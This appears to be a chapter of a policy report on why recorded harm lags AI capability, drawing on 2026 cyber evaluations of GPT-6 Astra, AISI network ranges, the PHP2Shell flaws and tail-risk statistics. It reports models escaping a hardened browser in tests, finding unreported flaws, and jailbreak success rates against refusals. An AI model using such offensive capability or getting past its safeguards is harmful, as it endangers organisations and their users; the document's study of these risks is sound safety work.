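OpenAI's Critical designation for Astra followed that order. In early August, OpenAI had only a few days of internal tests and expert opinions. By September 1, Astra had also scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led sessions, it also broke out of a hardened browser and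 gained full control of a hardened operating system.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar jump with simulated company networks (cyber ranges). In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI cautioned that its ranges were easier targets than real networks, then built harder ones in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

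*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. That puts the 95% lower limit on its success rate at about 78%, far above the 10% threshold in the worked example for cyberattacks. But AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result supports OpenAI's judgement about capability, but it can't be used to predict how often a criminal with the public version would get into a real company.

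Other tests leave more room for scores to improve. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, used real software and hardware and graded its challenges by difficulty.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

In biology, a model can be good at one part of an attack without making the whole attack possible. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a study of people without expertise. Those who had a frontier model as well as the internet had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus, compared with those who had only the internet. The laboratory trial with 153 novices, however, found no significant effect on whether they finished the work. CSIS compares an attacker's resources to a ladder and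 the harmful outcome to a gate the ladder must reach. AI can add rungs, but an attacker who lacks materials or a laboratory still can't cause the harm.

Harm can stay near zero for years and then rise abruptly. Suppose an attack has five steps, and attackers succeed at each of the first four 90% of the time but at the last only once in 1,000 tries. The whole attack then succeeds about once in 1,500 attempts, and more help with the four easy steps hardly changes that. If a new model raises their success rate at the last step to 50%, the attack succeeds about one time in three, 500 times as often as before.

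Rising test scores, a flat incident count and a small number of people with access together suggest that observed harm is no longer a guide to a model's capability. Analysts should therefore record, with each incident count, how many people could use the model, for how long and with which safeguards. Three months without an incident among a few hundred vetted testers is very weak evidence about what would happen after a broad release.

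### When defenders get there first

The flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, show how a capability can appear in the wider world and still cause little recorded harm. According to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026), researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but the bugs stayed in the software because nobody could exploit them. In 2026, a team at the security firm Calif used AI to help develop working attacks based on two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell. Both flaws are rated Critical on CVSS, with scores of 9.2 out of 10.

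Calif told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, about the flaw, and the largest web hosts got fixes before the public release on October 21. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit it to October 17. The internet company Cloudflare soon counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none succeed by October 22, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026).

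Some attacks succeeded in the following week. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) gives counts from deliberately vulnerable decoy servers and other sensors. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes a group with suspected links to China that had apparently used AI to help write its tools.

| Attackers | Attempts or targets | Successes | Rate |
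|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who attacked GreyNoise's sensors, October 21–28 | 209,276 attempts | 2 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| One suspected Chinese group | About 240 selected firewalls | 25 | About 1 in 10 |

The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the first counts attempts and the second counts targets. Still, the gap is so wide that an average over all attackers would be useless. Most attackers probably had no working attack, whereas the group had built one for a particular firewall. Three of its 25 victims were in an environment affiliated with the US government. In a separate case, attackers got password data from a European government body, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026).

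SC Media UK reported in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* that mass attacks had not followed by late October, and none appear to have come by early December. In late November, however, Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* a new flaw that reopened the same attack route.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the defenders' speed matters. Suppose a million servers have a flaw, and attackers break into 1% of the unpatched ones each week. If nobody installs the fix, the attackers take about 96,000 servers in ten weeks. If owners patch half of the remaining servers each week, the attackers take about 20,000. If the big hosts have also patched 80% of all the servers before the flaw becomes public, the attackers take about 4,000. The attackers' ability is the same in all three cases, but the harm is about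 24 times greater in the first than in the last.

Whittaker attributes the limited damage to the coordinated release of the fixes and also to luck, since the flaws were unusually hard to exploit. An analyst who saw only the damage would probably conclude that AI-assisted searches for flaws are not very dangerous. Better signs of the danger are high hazard ratings, a large number of attempts and unusually busy defenders, combined with few successes. When these appear together, a regulator should ask what would have happened if attackers had found the flaws a few months before anyone else.

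### Harm from ordinary methods

AI can also increase harm without any model doing something new. In November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how attackers combine security-testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses involved was new, and that standard precautions could have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

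These tools mostly make attacks faster and cheaper. Suppose a criminal working by hand can attack 20 organisations a year and gets into 1 in 20 of them, or one victim a year. An AI agent that gets into only 1 in 100 but can attack 2,000 a year would have 20 victims, so it would do 20 times the harm with a fifth of the success rate.

The height of a gate on CSIS's ladder represents how difficult an outcome is for a particular attacker to reach, not how bad it would be. A forgotten password at a company that supplies hospitals is a low gate, but getting past it may lead to a great deal of harm. Sexual deepfakes and psychological harm from chatbots don't depend on the most advanced models either.

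Investigators can check whether an attack's harm is a guide to the model's capability by replaying the attack in a safe environment with an older model. If a model from two years ago does as well as the one the attackers used, the incident is weak evidence that a new model has crossed a threshold for novel attacks. The incident may still be good evidence about the number of attempts, which matters for a threshold like OpenAI's High.

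The method a model uses in an incident is only a lower bound on its ability. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in most of the cases in which models reached real systems during tests in the summer of 2026, they got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Some of those models could do far more difficult things, but an attacker, human or AI, has no reason to use a rare flaw when a leaked password works.

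### The delay between release and harm

In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI would transform cyberattacks and defence within months. By late September software makers had issued fixes at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. In early November Martin quoted the NCSC's chief executive as saying that developers of the Linux kernel had patched more than a thousand flaws in a single month. Experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks.

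The November statements don't necessarily conflict. If criminals who used to work by hand switch to AI, the number of AI-assisted attacks rises even if the total number of attacks stays the same. Models released in the summer also didn't necessarily cause the rise since September, because many attackers were using cheap open models that may have been older.

Several delays separate a model's release from any record of the harm it enables. Criminals have to learn what the model can do and build tools around it. Victims may not notice an intrusion for months, and investigators then need time to establish whether AI was involved. Open-weight models also trail the best closed ones by some months, so attackers whom the closed models refuse have to wait for open ones to catch up.

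AISI reported in May 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete on their own was doubling every few months, as CSIS notes. If the doubling time is four months and harm appears a year after a model's release, today's recorded incidents involve models that could handle tasks only an eighth as long as the newest models can.

Analysts can measure this delay if they record four dates for each incident: the model's release, the first misuse, the discovery and the final severity grade. Suppose each undiscovered case of misuse has the same chance of coming to light every month, and half are found within 12 months. Only about 16% would be known after three months, so one known case would suggest about six in total. A new model with no known incidents should count as unobserved until the usual delay has passed.

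### Safeguards that look unnecessary

When a safeguard prevents harm, it also removes the evidence that it was needed. The response to the PHP flaws was expensive and disruptive. Banks in Japan went offline, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites. When the expected wave of attacks didn't come, people began to wonder whether the alarm had been justified. In December, Irei asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the episode had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria".

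The absence of damage can't by itself show whether a danger is real. For example, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that it is. If the danger is real, the chance of a disaster within a year is 80% without safeguards and 5% with them. If it isn't, there will be no disaster either way.

| Situation | Belief that the danger is real, before | Belief after a quiet year |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 50% | 17% |
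| Safeguards | 50% | 49% |

A year without observed harm is strong evidence that the danger was exaggerated if no safeguards were in place. With safeguards, it is almost no evidence that the danger was exaggerated or that the safeguards work, because either would explain the absence of harm.

Safeguards can reduce harm even as models become more capable. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick its models into giving disallowed cyber help, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High, refused 59% of requests, while Astra, which it rated Critical, refused 91.5%. The share that got through fell by almost four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. If attackers made the same number of requests and each success did the same damage, harm would fall by the same proportion. In practice, a successful attacker could do more with Astra, so the reduction would be smaller.

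The signs to look for are blocked attempts and what happens where the safeguard is missing. A developer whose filters stop 10,000 serious attempts a month has good reason to keep them, even if nobody gets hurt. Servers without the PHP fix and open models without refusals show roughly what would happen without safeguards, although their users differ from everyone else. The most direct method is to switch the safeguards off in a closed test, as AISI did with Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC responded to the result by urging organisations to reassess their resilience now, which it could not have justified from the damage so far.

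### Why the largest events matter most

Even a complete record of past harm can mislead when a few events cause most of the damage. One epidemic can kill a thousand times as many people as another, and financial losses from cyberattacks can vary as widely.

Statisticians often describe the largest events with a power law. Among events of at least a given size, the share that are also at least *k* times as large is:

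share = *k*^(−*α*)

The tail exponent, *α*, determines how quickly large events become rare. Extremes are more common when it is low. For a step from $1 billion to $100 billion, *k* is 100. With an exponent of 0.7, the share of events above $1 billion that also exceed $100 billion is 100^(−0.7), or about 1 in 25. With an exponent of 1.5, it is 1 in 1,000.

The table uses the earlier assumption that attacks costing $1 billion or more happen 0.2 times a year. The last two columns add the assumption that no attack can cost more than $10 trillion.

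| Tail exponent | Billion-dollar attacks that reach $100 billion | Average time between $100 billion attacks | Average loss per billion-dollar attack | Share of losses from attacks over $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 in 25 | 125 years | $35 billion | 80% |
| 1.0 | 1 in 100 | 500 years | $9 billion | 50% |
| 1.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 years | $3 billion | 9% |

With an exponent of 0.7, most of the expected loss comes from events that nobody alive has seen. Without an upper limit on losses, the average would be infinite for any exponent of 1 or below. In practice, the average of past losses therefore keeps jumping as new records occur.

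Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb found this pattern in *Tail risk of contagious diseases* (2020). They studied 72 epidemics from the past 2,500 years that had each killed more than 1,000 people, and estimated a tail exponent below 1. Ancient death tolls are little better than guesses, but the conclusion held when Cirillo and Taleb varied the figures and left out some of the events. Deaths can't exceed the world's population, so the true average is finite, but it is far higher than the average of past epidemics. On this evidence, a developer who treats COVID-19 as the worst case would leave out the events that matter most. It is harder to say how well ancient plagues predict modern ones, since medicine has improved but travel has become much faster.

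The evidence for cyberattacks is more mixed. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2010) estimated an exponent of about 0.7 for the number of people whose personal data a breach exposes. *Hype and Heavy Tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) found that American breaches fitted a log-normal distribution, which also produces very large events but whose tail eventually thins out faster than a power law's. Both papers counted records, not money, and large breaches cost less per record. If a breach with ten times as many records costs about six times as much, an exponent of 0.7 for records becomes about 0.9 for money, and roughly 1 in 65 breaches costing at least $1 billion would reach $100 billion.

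A regulator can't reliably estimate how often attacks will reach $100 billion from only a few cases. Suppose ten attacks have cost more than $1 billion and the best estimate of the exponent is 1.0. The 95% interval would run from about 0.4 to 1.6, so the share of attacks this large that reach $100 billion could be anywhere from 1 in 6 to 1 in 1,600. Even if the exponent were 0.7, there would be about a two-thirds chance that none of the ten had reached $100 billion.

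AI might also change the exponent itself. An attacker who breaks into companies one at a time does damage in proportion to the work involved, but a flaw in software that most websites share could let a single attacker reach millions of victims at once. If models make such flaws easier to find, the largest attacks could become more common even if typical attacks stay the same size, and we could not predict that change from past losses.

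The simplest sign of a heavy tail is that one event dominates the total harm. Analysts can check for this by recalculating the average without the largest event. If the average falls by half, it is a poor basis for a threshold, and they should calculate results for several possible tail exponents and publish each one.

### Harms that leave no second observation

The formula for revising a rate after an incident works for billion-dollar attacks because companies recover and analysts can apply the new estimate the following year. If a harm is permanent, the new estimate comes too late to protect whatever was lost.

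A developer who waits for the first event before strengthening safeguards accepts the harm from that event, however rare or common such events are. That may be reasonable if the event costs $1 billion and insurers can cover it, but it would be terrible if the event killed seven million people. If the event killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from it. Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence about that risk, because nobody could ever observe that humanity had died out.

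Smaller harms can also be permanent. If thieves publish a model's weights, its developer can't recall the copies, and a new virus that has spread through the population may never disappear. A harm is likely to be irreversible if it can copy itself, spreads faster than people can respond, or disables the people who would respond. Practitioners have to check the scenario for these signs before anything happens, because the record will contain no examples.

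### Whether to wait for evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Tests before release provide earlier evidence, but the report also warns of an "evaluation gap" because their results don't reliably predict what happens in actual use.

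Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), want policy to follow evidence and call for measures that would produce that evidence faster. These include incentives for testing before release, more disclosure by companies, monitoring of harm after release and legal protection for independent researchers. Such measures would reduce several of the failures above. For example, disclosure would reveal blocked attempts, and monitoring would shorten the delay before analysts learn about harm.

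Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly even when its abilities improve quickly. They distrust estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe because nobody has a sound way to calculate them, and a policy based on them could justify almost any restriction. Restrictions also do harm. If governments allow only a few companies to hold powerful models, defenders elsewhere lose access, and a failure at one of those companies matters more. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient by improving the defences that stop an attack wherever it comes from. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't easily tell whether it is for marketing or fraud, but a spam filter or a bank can often stop the fraud later.

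The events of 2026 give this view considerable support. People using AI to search for flaws found the PHP flaws and got fixes to the biggest hosts before most attackers had a working method. Ordinary precautions would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC saw. Safeguards also have visible drawbacks. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security.

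Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reply to this kind of argument in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They object to requiring regulators to meet a high standard of proof before acting, because the available evidence is biased. Companies decide what to disclose about their own products, researchers find some harms much easier to measure than others, and harms with precedents get more attention than new ones. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades demanding more proof while the damage continued. Casper and colleagues therefore list 15 policies that would help governments find and study risks, such as registering and documenting advanced models, and argue that these should come first.

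The Anthropic break-ins illustrate their point about disclosure, since a regulator who demanded evidence of such incidents in June would have been told there was none.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that this is an argument for transparency, which they also favour, and not for restricting models because of harms nobody has seen. Casper and colleagues could reply that transparency doesn't help with a harm whose first occurrence is already intolerable. Both replies are good, and they leave a narrower disagreement than the papers' titles suggest. All of these researchers want governments to collect more evidence now, but they differ over what governments should do in the meantime, which depends largely on how bad the worst events could be.

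Suppose a model without strong safeguards would add 0.02 billion-dollar attacks a year, the whole tolerance in the worked example, and that safeguards costing $200 million a year in delays and blocked work would prevent them. With a tail exponent of 1.5, the extra attacks would cost about $60 million a year on average, so the safeguards would cost more than three times what they saved. With an exponent of 0.7, the extra attacks would cost about $700 million a year, and the safeguards would be well worth their cost. Two regulators who agreed about the model, the attackers and the cost of safeguards could therefore reach opposite decisions because they assumed different exponents, and a decade of attacks isn't enough data to estimate the exponent precisely.

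A regulator can use different rules for different harms. Phishing and ordinary extortion are frequent, and most victims recover, so it makes sense to start with light safeguards and tighten them as incident counts come in. For an engineered pandemic or an attack that disables a country's power grid, the regulator should be willing to act on test results alone, even if they are uncertain and no such event has happened. Resilience is worth paying for in both cases, but a country can't build up vaccine stocks or replace its old software in the few months between one model and the next.

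Precaution based on tests also needs limits, or it is open to the objection that it could justify anything. The developer should name the harm, describe the path to it and say which test result would change its mind. OpenAI met part of this standard with Astra. It published its threshold and much of its evidence, and delayed the model for several weeks. If the tests had overstated the danger, the company and its customers would have lost some time, whereas waiting for an attack to prove that Astra was dangerous would have meant letting people be harmed first.
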